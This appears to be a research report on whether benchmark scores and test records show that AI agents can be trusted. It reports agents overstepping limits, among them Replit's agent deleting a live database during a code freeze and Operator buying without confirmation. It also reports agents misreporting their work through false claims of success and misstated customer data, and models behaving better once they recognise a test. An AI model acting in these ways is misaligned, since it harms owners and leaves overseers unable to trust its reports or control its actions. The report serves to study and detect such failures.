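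People's trust matched the quality of the plan 50% of the time and the result of the execution 64% of the time. Trusting every execution would have been right 52% of the time, so people did only somewhat better than blind trust. They may have done no better on plans, because half of the agent's original plans were fully correct and people who couldn't edit them would have scored 50% by trusting them all. Taking part in planning or execution had no significant effect on people's general trust in the assistant.

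The participants never saw a benchmark score, so this study can't show how a published score affects delegation to an agent. The experiments that did vary stated accuracy used a simple classifier. Their results may understate how much scores influence agents' users, who often have little experience to compare with a published score. None of the 20 people in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had used a comparable agent, although all had used ChatGPT. An agent's mistakes can also be hard to notice, especially if the owner relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

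### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze meant to prevent any change to live systems. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

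According to Tom's Hardware, Lemkin had already complained of unauthorised changes, overwritten code and invented data, yet he still seemed positive about the product at the end of the eighth day, the day before he discovered the deletion. This looks like the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues measured, though one man's posts can't establish that.

Lemkin also believed the agent's statement about the rollback. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also reversed database changes, but the passage refers to the development environment, and the lost data was in production. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's statements if he had known what he has since learned.

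Few of the metrics available at the time could have helped him foresee the problem. Fortune's article mentions that another company's model, Claude Opus 4, had coded on its own for nearly seven hours, but the length of a run doesn't show whether an agent will respect a freeze. SWE-bench Verified wouldn't have shown it either, because it only tests the finished patch. τ-bench was more relevant, because a careful reader could have learned from its repeated runs that agents break written rules unpredictably. But it didn't test Replit's product or distinguish trivial wrong changes from disastrous ones.

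A compliance rate with severity levels, like the one Rabanser and colleagues later published, would have been a better warning, but it wouldn't have protected the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving rollback and starting work on a planning-only mode for the agent.

Rabanser and colleagues mention two other systems that looked capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. One of them, OpenAI's Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A score based on the final result could count that as a success if the agent bought the right item. A user needs to know how often the agent asks before it pays. If it asked 95% of the time, one purchase in 20 would still go through without permission.

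The other system, a New York City government chatbot, gave businesses illegal advice. It answered questions rather than acting for anyone, so it is a weaker example. A general accuracy score would have measured little of its knowledge of city rules, but a test written by people who know those rules might have exposed the problem.

### What users worry about

In December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common concern was unreliability, including invented facts, fake citations and the burden of checking. It was raised by 26.7% of people, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%). People raised 2.3 concerns on average, so 26.7% is not the share who considered unreliability the most important.

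The survey doesn't show that misleading metrics caused the concern. The interviewer asked whether AI in general could develop in ways contrary to what people valued. Personal experience is a more likely source. Across the full interviews, 37% of people complained that unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had encountered it themselves.

Everyone in the sample was also an active Claude user. People who had given up on AI after a bad experience were mostly absent, so the survey provides little evidence about disuse.

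### Incentives to publish weak scores

Data are lacking on which scores developers withhold and how buyers react to discredited scores. The claim that incentives make the problem worse is therefore an argument rather than an empirical finding.

Developers can raise the score they publish without making a false statement, by choosing which benchmark and which run to report. An agent that really completes 40% of its tasks scores about 37% with the sound grader described earlier and 48% with the one that accepts 20% of wrong work, so a developer who can pick the benchmark has a reason to publish the 48%. A developer can also run the same benchmark several times and report the best result. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten will be about 2.3 points above the average.

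Buyers who suspect that some scores are unsound but can't tell which ones will discount them all. A developer who pays for careful grading then gets a lower score and no extra credibility, so has less reason to pay for it again. As sound scores become rarer, buyers have reason to discount more heavily, in a cycle that economists call adverse selection.

Several things limit how much misleading metrics distort trust. Buyers can try an agent on their own work, and the speed-dating experiments suggest that they would then rely somewhat less on a stated figure. Developers who depend on repeat customers also lose if someone exposes an inflated score. OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for two coding benchmarks after its own audits found faults in them. A sceptic could answer that leading models were already scoring around 80% on both, so OpenAI lost little by dropping them.

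Those withdrawals would make a good test of whether distrust spreads. Researchers could show procurement staff the same agent scores, tell half the staff about the faulty benchmarks, and measure whether that half also puts less trust in a score from a benchmark that passed an independent audit. Telling some of that half about the audit as well would show whether knowing about it restores the score's credibility.

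## What records let an outsider check a claimed success?

A buyer can tell a sound score from a weak one only if someone other than the developer can check it. A claim about an agent is verifiable to the degree that someone other than the claimant can check it from evidence. Either of the obvious pieces of evidence, the agent's closing message and the final state of the system, can look right when the work went wrong.

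### Claims of completion

An agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 when the database shows no refund. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, uses the term "false success" for cases where an agent says it has completed a task but the environment shows that it has not.

Advani analysed 9,876 published trajectories of eight models on τ²-bench and classified the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's closing message. In 616 of them (36%), the agent falsely claimed success. In 753, it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person. The other 361 were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them. If every successful run also ended with a claim of completion, about 7% of all such claims would be false.

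GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen often argued in its written reasoning that the action should have worked, without checking the database. On the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in only 3% of failures. An independent check may reduce false claims, but τ²-bench has only one setting with such a check, so something else about the telecom tasks could explain the low rate.

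Coding agents also reported false successes on AppWorld, where they handle email, payments and shopping and then mark their own work as a success or a failure. They marked 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (76%) as successes. Those runs came from older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani left out agents that always report success and runs that ended without a report.

Companies often monitor an agent by having another model read the transcript and decide whether the run succeeded. Advani tested five judge models with five different prompts on τ²-bench. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Confident wording misled the judges, which rated runs that ended in a false claim as more complete than runs that ended in an honest admission of failure. The best judge scored 0.64 without the agent's closing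 message and 0.58 with it.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a judge did no better than chance on the original τ-bench, with an AUROC of 0.43 (95% interval 0.36 to 0.50). Success on this benchmark depends on the final state of the database, which the transcript doesn't show. A judge with tools to query the database would be doing a different task that takes more resources.

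A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Advani reports that flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge, but these figures exaggerate the classifier's advantage because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. The published precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, so flagging 10% of the judge's runs could catch at most 22% of them. The classifier still has a real advantage in AUROC, which doesn't depend on this mix. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell to about 0.69 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. The classifier can help people choose which runs to check, but it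 can't replace looking at the database.

### Correct results, wrong procedure

Checking the database can also miss an agent's false statements. In one τ-bench task, a customer, Mei Brown, complains about a delayed flight and falsely says she is a Gold member. GPT-5 looked her up and found that her membership was "regular". It then passed her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member and asking for an exception. The agent had made the required lookup and changed nothing in the database, so the grader gave it full marks. The colleague would probably have granted Brown compensation she wasn't entitled to.

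Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call it corrupt success when an agent reaches the correct end state while breaking the required procedure. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. A GPT-5 judge read each transcript alongside the policy and the expected result. A success counted as clean only if the agent obeyed the policy, described it correctly, did what it said it had done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question.

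| Agent | Shop, all successes | Shop, clean successes | Airline, all successes | Airline, clean successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the setting. In the shop setting, Mistral ranked above Kimi when all successes were counted, but below it when corrupt ones were excluded.

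The definition is broad enough to count misdescribing a cancellation rule as the same kind of failure as making a forbidden change to a booking. In 13 of GPT-5's 32 corrupt successes on airline tasks, the agent did or offered something that broke policy. Misstatements can still matter. For example, Kimi booked the right flight for one customer but told him it left at 5 pm when it left at 11 pm.

Cao and colleagues reviewed all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and confirmed about 95% of them. They didn't review the unflagged successes in the same way, so the true share of successes with violations could be higher if the judge missed some. The test itself caused some of the violations. In four of Mistral's runs, the agent appeared not to carry out an action it had agreed to, but the simulation had ended the conversation too early.

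A false success requires a failed task and a corrupt success requires a passed one, so no single run can be both. An outsider needs the final state to catch the missing refund, and the messages and tool results to catch the note about Gold membership. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, add that a pass can conceal dangerous actions and argue that evaluators should analyse agents' logs systematically.

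### Four checks on a recorded pass

Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, combined several such checks and applied them to scores that benchmarks had already recorded. They began with Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks that scripts grade against experts' answers. In one worked example, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored full marks on a medical task about annotating a genetic variant.

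The auditors first rerun the benchmark's own grader on the agent's saved output. Sol's output passed again. If it had failed, they would have recorded a contradiction. When a grader can't run outside its original setting, they mark the pass as unverified.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) explains that a rerun can't settle where an answer came from, because a benchmark can verify that a result is right without showing whether the agent simply found it. Sediqin and colleagues trace the source of each answer value. They use the reference answer, which the agent wasn't given, to identify the values that matter, then search the trajectory to see whether each one appears in the output of a command the agent ran, in something it read, in text it typed by hand, or nowhere. A model judge votes three times on unclear cases, and they reject a pass only if a majority of the votes go against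 it. In one task, the agent Sol was required to compute an answer that was printed in the prompt, so they rejected its pass as a copied answer. Even if the benchmark is at fault for printing the answer, the pass isn't evidence that Sol can do the computation.

Next, the auditors compare the agent's final message with the verdict from the rerun. They don't use the original score because a grading mistake would make an honest agent look dishonest. Sol's claim of success matched the rerun's verdict.

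Finally, they run the agent on the same task five more times. The scores must all fall in the same band (pass, partial or fail). Sol scored 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, so it failed this check too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all four checks on a task about pricing American options. The grader confirmed its pass, all 60 credited values came from commands it had run or inputs it had read, its claim was true, and it scored full marks on every repeat.

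An agent can evade the tracing step by putting an invented number into a program and running the program. Sediqin and colleagues tested the step by planting correct answers in runs it had cleared. The step flagged 36 of 38 when nothing in the run accounted for the value, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written the value.

Passing every repeat is also a demanding standard, since an agent that succeeds on 95% of its attempts at a task has only a 77% chance of passing five in a row. The results are also noisy. Sonnet 4.6 changed bands on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of repeats, but on 46% of a 50-task subset in another.

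### What happened to the other passes?

Sediqin and colleagues checked 84 passes by five agents on Agents' Last Exam, and 19 cleared all four checks (22.6%, 95% confidence interval 15.0% to 32.6%). They then applied the method to published runs of five agents on Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a computer's command line, and 76 of 180 passes cleared all four checks (42.2%, interval 35.2% to 49.5%).

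| Passes remaining | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded by the benchmark | 84 | 180 |
| After rerunning the grader | 50 | 156 |
| After also repeating the task | 34 | 90 |
| After all four checks | 19 | 76 |

The passes that didn't clear include ones the auditors couldn't check, so failing to clear doesn't show that a pass was false. On Agents' Last Exam, 34 passes failed the first check. The grader gave a different verdict on 23 of them, and the auditors couldn't reproduce a verdict for the other 11. Tracing rejected 31 passes, nine of them because they had no values to trace. Even a different verdict doesn't establish that the first was wrong, because good work could fail the second time if a file was missing from the saved output.

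A pass may be genuine even if the agent fails when the task is repeated. The later failure shows only that the agent can't be relied on to do the task again. Instability was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. The first three checks, which examine the recorded run itself, rejected at most 55 of the 180 passes, so at least 125 (69%) survived them. That figure is more relevant than 42.2% to whether the leaderboard's passes were real.

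The fourth check can also be too lenient, because it requires the repeats to agree with each other but not with the recorded score. One of the 19 cleared passes is a Gemini 3.6 Flash run with a recorded score of 1, although all five repeats scored 0.

The researchers work at Centific and published the study as a preprint. They promised to release their code only once the paper is accepted, so outsiders can't yet rerun the audit. They did check many of the judge's guilty verdicts by hand, including all 49 against Sol on Agents' Last Exam. Most of the rejected passes didn't depend on those verdicts. Rerunning the grader and repeating the task accounted for 50 of the 65 on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench.

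### What an evaluation has to keep

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe trying to choose between two published SWE-bench Verified scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell which to cite. The two teams had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official one had since changed its version label.

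An outsider could have answered the question with a few more records. The list below combines their template for documenting a run with the records that the checks above require.

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
|---|---|
| Version of the benchmark and list of tasks used | Whether two scores cover the same tasks |
| The grader's code and version | Whether it gives the same verdict again |
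| Scaffold version, instructions, tools and step limit | Whether a difference in scores could come from the scaffold |
| Exact copy of the computer environment | Whether the task still runs as it did |
| Model, provider, settings and date | Which model ran, since providers can change what a name refers to |
| Full trajectory, with tool results and screenshots | How the agent got its result |
| Submitted output and final state | Whether the work exists and is correct |
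| Every run attempted, including discarded ones | Whether the developer published only its best run |
| Text processed, time and money spent | How much computation the score required |

An outsider's check can fail because the record omits a small detail. Evaluators often identify the computer environment by a tag, a label that its maintainers can later attach to different software. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, is safer because practically any change to the file changes the code. Shao and colleagues therefore store hashes of submitted work in their audit records, along with pointers to the exact events and lines behind each judgement. Records should also include screenshots, because both model judges in the audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues missed more false fails without them.

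The scaffold may need more than one record. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes recording some facts once per release and others for every run, because a user's settings or a project's instructions can override the defaults. If the scaffold can also change during a run, an outsider can't tell from its version number alone which controls were in force when the agent acted.

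Records like these let outsiders find problems that the original evaluators missed. Advani's trajectories came from a public leaderboard, as did the Terminal-Bench runs. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On one of them, ALE-Bench, the top ten agents tied when each run was judged only on whether it beat the median human. The contest's own scores separated them, which no one could have discovered from a table of pass rates.

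### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then checked how much of this information well-known benchmark papers provide. They scored each of twelve papers 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five areas: the identity of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model's settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and the four on older question-and-answer or short coding tests averaged 0.66. Among the agent papers, AgentBench scored highest, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight agent papers reported what its runs cost or identified its environment by a hash.

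Scoring the scaffold, which applies only to the agent papers, doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because leaving it out would lower the agent papers' average slightly, to 0.36. Uneven scoring explains a little of the gap. The paper on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, got full marks for cost because it reported the computation used in training, while SWE-bench reported the same kind of figure and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would reduce the average for the older tests to 0.59.

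One auditor scored all twelve papers in a single pass, and the sample is too small to represent the field. The audit covers the papers that introduced these benchmarks, not the announcements in which developers report new scores. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and they stress that a careful experiment can score poorly on disclosure. A fully documented run can still use a faulty grader. Moghadasi and Ghaderi recommend having the test software write the record automatically after each run, which would take almost no effort once set up.

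### Leakage, privacy and expense

There are good reasons to withhold some records. The tracing check requires the reference answers, and a successful trajectory is a worked solution. Publishing either can contaminate the test for later models and make their scores unreliable.

Removing sensitive information from logs protects people but can also remove evidence. Logs from a real shop contain names, addresses and payment details, and a coding agent's logs may contain passwords and a company's unreleased software. If the evaluator deletes every card number, an auditor can't confirm that a refund went to the right card. Privacy is a minor problem for τ-bench because its customers are invented.

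For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks themselves and shared all the logs. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than two dollars each. Running each one five times would have cost about $200,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of about 115,000 per run, which is roughly the length of a novel. They are cheap to store, but nobody could read them all, so reviewers have to rely on samples or on software with its own error rate.

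A third party can reduce leakage by keeping the tasks private and running the agents itself, as ARC Prize does with a restricted set of its games. Developers then can't choose which run to report, and the answers stay off the web. Tasks can still leak because every request sends the text of a task to the company that runs the model. Outsiders also have to trust the grader, unless the third party publishes the grading code and some examples of graded runs.

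Evaluators can also publish a hash of the sealed records on the day of the test and release the records after retiring the tasks. An auditor can then confirm that nobody has edited the files since then, but not that they include every run. For the auditor to check that too, the evaluator would have to announce the number of runs before starting.

Where records must stay confidential, an auditor can examine a sample under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor has to choose the sample at random, because a developer could leave out the doubtful runs. If a fifth of an agent's recorded passes were wrong, an auditor who could recognise a wrong pass would have about a 1% chance of finding none in a sample of 20. A small sample can therefore reveal a widespread problem without the developer having to release the whole test.

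## How much testing can show that serious failures are rare?

A sample of 20 runs is enough to catch a widespread fault, but it has a 99.8% chance of missing a fault that affects one run in 10,000. The failures that owners fear most, such as a deleted database or a large payment to the wrong account, may be that rare or rarer. Evaluators will therefore often find none, and have to work out how much a clean record proves.

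### The limit after a clean record

Suppose an agent has the same chance $p$ of a serious failure on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

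The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean runs the limit is about 1%, and it takes about 30,000 clean runs to get it below 1 in 10,000. The table applies these limits to an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Serious failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
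| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 10 days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 100 days |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 every 2.7 years |

These are the highest failure rates consistent with a clean record, and the true rate may be far lower. But an owner who wants to rule out one serious failure a week at this volume needs about 21,000 clean runs, many more than most agent benchmarks provide.

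If one failure occurs, the same claim requires more runs. The chance of seeing at most one failure must now be 5%, which happens when $np$ is about 4.74, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs. The evaluator should fix the rule in advance. An evaluator who plans 30,000 runs and adds 17,000 only after seeing a failure has an almost 8% chance, rather than 5%, of passing an agent that fails once in 10,000 jobs.

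Requiring zero failures can also reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 jobs fails a tenth as often as the 1-in-10,000 standard allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs. A test of 47,000 runs that allows one failure would pass this agent 92% of the time.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's runs cost less than two dollars each, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $55,000. Checking them may cost more. If a person spent five minutes on each run looking for harm that an automated grader could miss, it would take 2,500 hours.

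### Why testing alone can't establish extreme reliability

Engineers have faced this problem with much stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Seeing a single failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

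Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Reliability growth models use the times between past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. For one program, it predicted that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

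*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why testing has diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to find and each repair improves the program less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. At the 130th failure, the ratio was 70.

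They also calculated what a clean record implies about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a system with $t_0$ hours of failure-free operation will survive another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

so a month without failure gives only even odds of another month. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, such an observer would first need to see a billion.

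Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but run quickly in tests. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. AI agents fit this exception to some extent, because evaluators can run thousands of simulated jobs at once. Many owners would also accept a far less demanding target than one failure in a billion. But someone still has to decide whether each result was right, which Butler and Finelli say often takes longer than running the test.

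### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the clean-record formula to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars have a death rate no higher than that, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

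That is the minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. By the same method, cars that were 20% safer than human drivers would have to cover about 5 billion miles before the difference became statistically significant. Injuries are much easier to study because about 70 times as many injuries as deaths are reported. About 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

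A participant in a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected to the assumption of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a good objection to the idea that nobody could ever collect the evidence, but it doesn't answer Kalra and Paddock's main point that developers can't collect it before selling the cars. In the same discussion, Strigini (2025) also notes that the calculation assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes, which is hard to maintain for 14 years.

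### Disengagements

When serious accidents are too rare to count, evaluators may count a more common event instead. California requires companies that test automated cars with a safety driver to report disengagements, which occur when the driver takes over or the system gives up control. Observers have often used these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

Suppose one company tests in a crowded city centre and tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble. It records 50 disengagements in 100,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. A second company tests on quiet suburban roads and tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems likely. It records five over the same distance, or one every 20,000 miles. The second company looks ten times safer, although its cars may be worse and its testing is more dangerous.

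The count of driver takeovers leaves out what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Developers can estimate this by reconstructing the event, as Kalra and Paddock describe, but a bare total counts a prevented collision the same as an unnecessary precaution. A company can also improve its count by discouraging its drivers from taking over. Once the cars have no driver, there are no takeovers to count, so the metric can't show how safe they are in the service customers use.

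Counting how often people interrupt an AI agent has the same flaw. The number may fall because the agent has improved, because its owner has given it easier work, or because people have stopped watching.

### Crash rates

Crash rates are a better metric because they measure harm per mile and can be compared with human driving. Waymo publishes such a comparison for the 271.3 million miles its taxis had covered without a human driver by June 2026.

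| Crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be as small as about 85%, even if the benchmark is exact. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, leaves freeways out of the benchmark, and weights it towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police.

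Waymo has an interest in the result, but others have checked it. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government. They reduced 1,692 reports to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those that weren't crashes on public roads with the automation in control. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 22% of the remaining 736 to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. They still had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, since no national rule requires operators to publish them.

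The two analyses found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%. Results for all police-reportable crashes varied more between cities, according to Carrier Management (2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The choice of benchmark probably explains part of why the reduction was smaller in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, but Waymo's taxis there drive mainly where crashes are more common. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, cites an estimate that a human driver covering the same streets would crash over 30% more often than the county average.

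Even this much driving would barely be enough to show that Waymo's death rate is below the national average. If Waymo had driven all 271.3 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just below the 2024 US average of 1.20 that Scanlon and colleagues give. That average also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, which gives it enough cases to analyse.

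These results don't apply to other companies' cars or to roads that Waymo doesn't serve. AI agents mostly lack even this kind of evidence because, as Pan and colleagues note, reports of AI failures rarely include a measure of use, such as the number of jobs or tool calls. For example, we know that Replit's agent deleted a database, but we can't calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how many jobs the agent had done.

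### What the calculation assumes about agents

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. If evaluators run 300 tasks 100 times each and see no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, depending on how much the task determines whether the agent fails.

Failures in use can also share a cause. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. At 1,000 jobs a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 36 serious failures a year, but they could all happen in one afternoon after a supplier changes a date format. An owner who can correct one bad payment every ten days may not be able to correct 36 at once.

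The test must also resemble the work. Let $w$ be the share of real jobs that are of a kind the test never includes. A clean record on $n$ runs leaves open the possibility that the agent fails on all of them, so the limit becomes

$$p_{\max} \approx (1-w)\frac{3}{n} + w$$

If one real job in 1,000 is of an untested kind, the upper limit on the serious failure rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000, even after a million clean runs. Nobody can measure this untested share, $w$, exactly, because it includes requests that the evaluators didn't think of.

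A clean record is also weaker evidence if the grader misses some serious failures. If the grader catches a share $d$ of them, the limit rises to about $3/(dn)$, so a grader that misses half doubles the limit. A grader that checks only the final database would miss every leaked customer record.

Pan and colleagues argue that test results support a claim only about the exact configuration tested, and that evidence can expire when the model, the prompt or a tool changes. An attempted repair can make a system worse, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse. If a provider replaces the model every 60 days, an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day completes 60,000 with each version. Even if none of those jobs fails, the results can show only that the version's failure rate is below about 1 in 20,000, and by then the version is about to be replaced.

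### Models that recognise a test

An agent may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. They also found evidence that believing they are in a test makes models take fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule.

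Suppose an agent recognises a share $r$ of its $n$ test runs and never misbehaves in those. Only the other $(1-r)n$ runs are evidence about its ordinary behaviour. If $r$ were 20.6%, a clean record on 30,000 runs would support a slightly weaker upper limit on the failure rate, about 1 in 7,900 instead of 1 in 10,000. If $r$ were 99%, only 300 of those runs would count as evidence.

The estimate of a small loss is probably too optimistic. A test of whether an agent will steal a password has to give it an opportunity to steal one, and the agent may recognise the test by that opportunity. It would then behave well in the runs meant to catch it, while the routine runs it mistook for real work would give it no chance to do harm. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so researchers who rely on that reasoning may undercount how often models recognise tests.

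Evaluators can make tests harder for the agent to recognise by building them from records of real jobs. They can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar jobs in deployment, but for rare failures this comparison needs as much data as showing that the failures are rare.

### Evidence from earlier versions

An owner rarely starts with no knowledge at all. The formula from Littlewood and Strigini for predicting future operation can include earlier experience. In its simplest form, with jobs in place of hours, the chance that an agent with $n$ clean jobs completes another $m$ without a serious failure is

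$$P(\text{no failure in the next } m) = \frac{b+n}{b+n+m}$$

where $b$ is the number of clean jobs that the owner credits to the agent in advance. Suppose the current version has completed 30,000 jobs without a serious failure, and the previous version completed 270,000. With no credit for the older record, the chance of another 30,000 clean jobs is 50%. With full credit it is 91%, and with one-tenth credit 66%.

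The result depends heavily on how much credit is justified, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A developer's reputation doesn't help much. Their method gives a developer's next agent a 6 in 7 chance of meeting a standard if its last five agents all met it and nothing else is known. They warn that anyone who claims a million hours of reliability after a thousand hours of testing must have believed most of that claim before the test began.

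### Tests aimed at dangerous situations

Most jobs give an agent little chance to do serious harm, so testing on random jobs wastes effort. Suppose serious failures happen only when a request conflicts with a standing instruction, such as a freeze on changes to live systems, and that one job in 1,000 involves such a conflict. If an agent completes 3,000 tests involving such conflicts without a failure, it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, and so in fewer than 1 in a million jobs overall. Reaching the same limit with randomly chosen jobs would take 3 million runs.

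The thousandfold saving requires a complete list of the dangerous situations, a good estimate of how often they arise, and tests as difficult as the real cases. If agents also fail seriously in an ordinary-looking situation that isn't on the list, the limit of 1 in a million is wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini regard stress testing of software as more useful for finding bugs than for measuring dependability. Engineers can overload a bridge and, if it holds, infer that it will hold a normal load. Software failures, they argue, come from particular combinations of events, so there is no single stress to increase. Agents may be somewhat more predictable under stress than conventional programs, but some agents tested on GAIA lost up to a third of their accuracy when questions were reworded. A stress test that finds a serious failure is therefore stronger evidence than one that finds none.

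### Deployment in stages

Testing an agent on real work solves the problem of unrepresentative tests, provided the owner can tolerate the failures it reveals. An owner might start the agent on 100 jobs a day and have people check every result. After 30 days without a serious failure, the upper limit on the serious failure rate is 1 in 1,000. Moving straight to 1,000 jobs a day could therefore cause up to one serious failure a day on average.

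The owner can use the same formula to decide how quickly to expand the agent's use. After $n$ clean jobs, the next $kn$ jobs could plausibly bring up to $3k$ serious failures. Giving the agent as many jobs again therefore risks about three failures, and ten times as many risks about 30. Monitoring reduces this risk if the owner stops the agent at the first failure. But if the owner takes a week to notice, an agent that does 1,000 jobs a day and fails once in 1,000 will have caused about seven failures.

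This approach assumes that early jobs resemble later ones. Scanlon and colleagues describe how that assumption failed for an automated driving service in San Francisco. During early testing, the cars drove in areas with fewer crashes than the county average. After the commercial launch, passengers took them to busier and riskier parts of the city. An owner who starts an agent on simple requests will likewise learn little about how it handles difficult ones.

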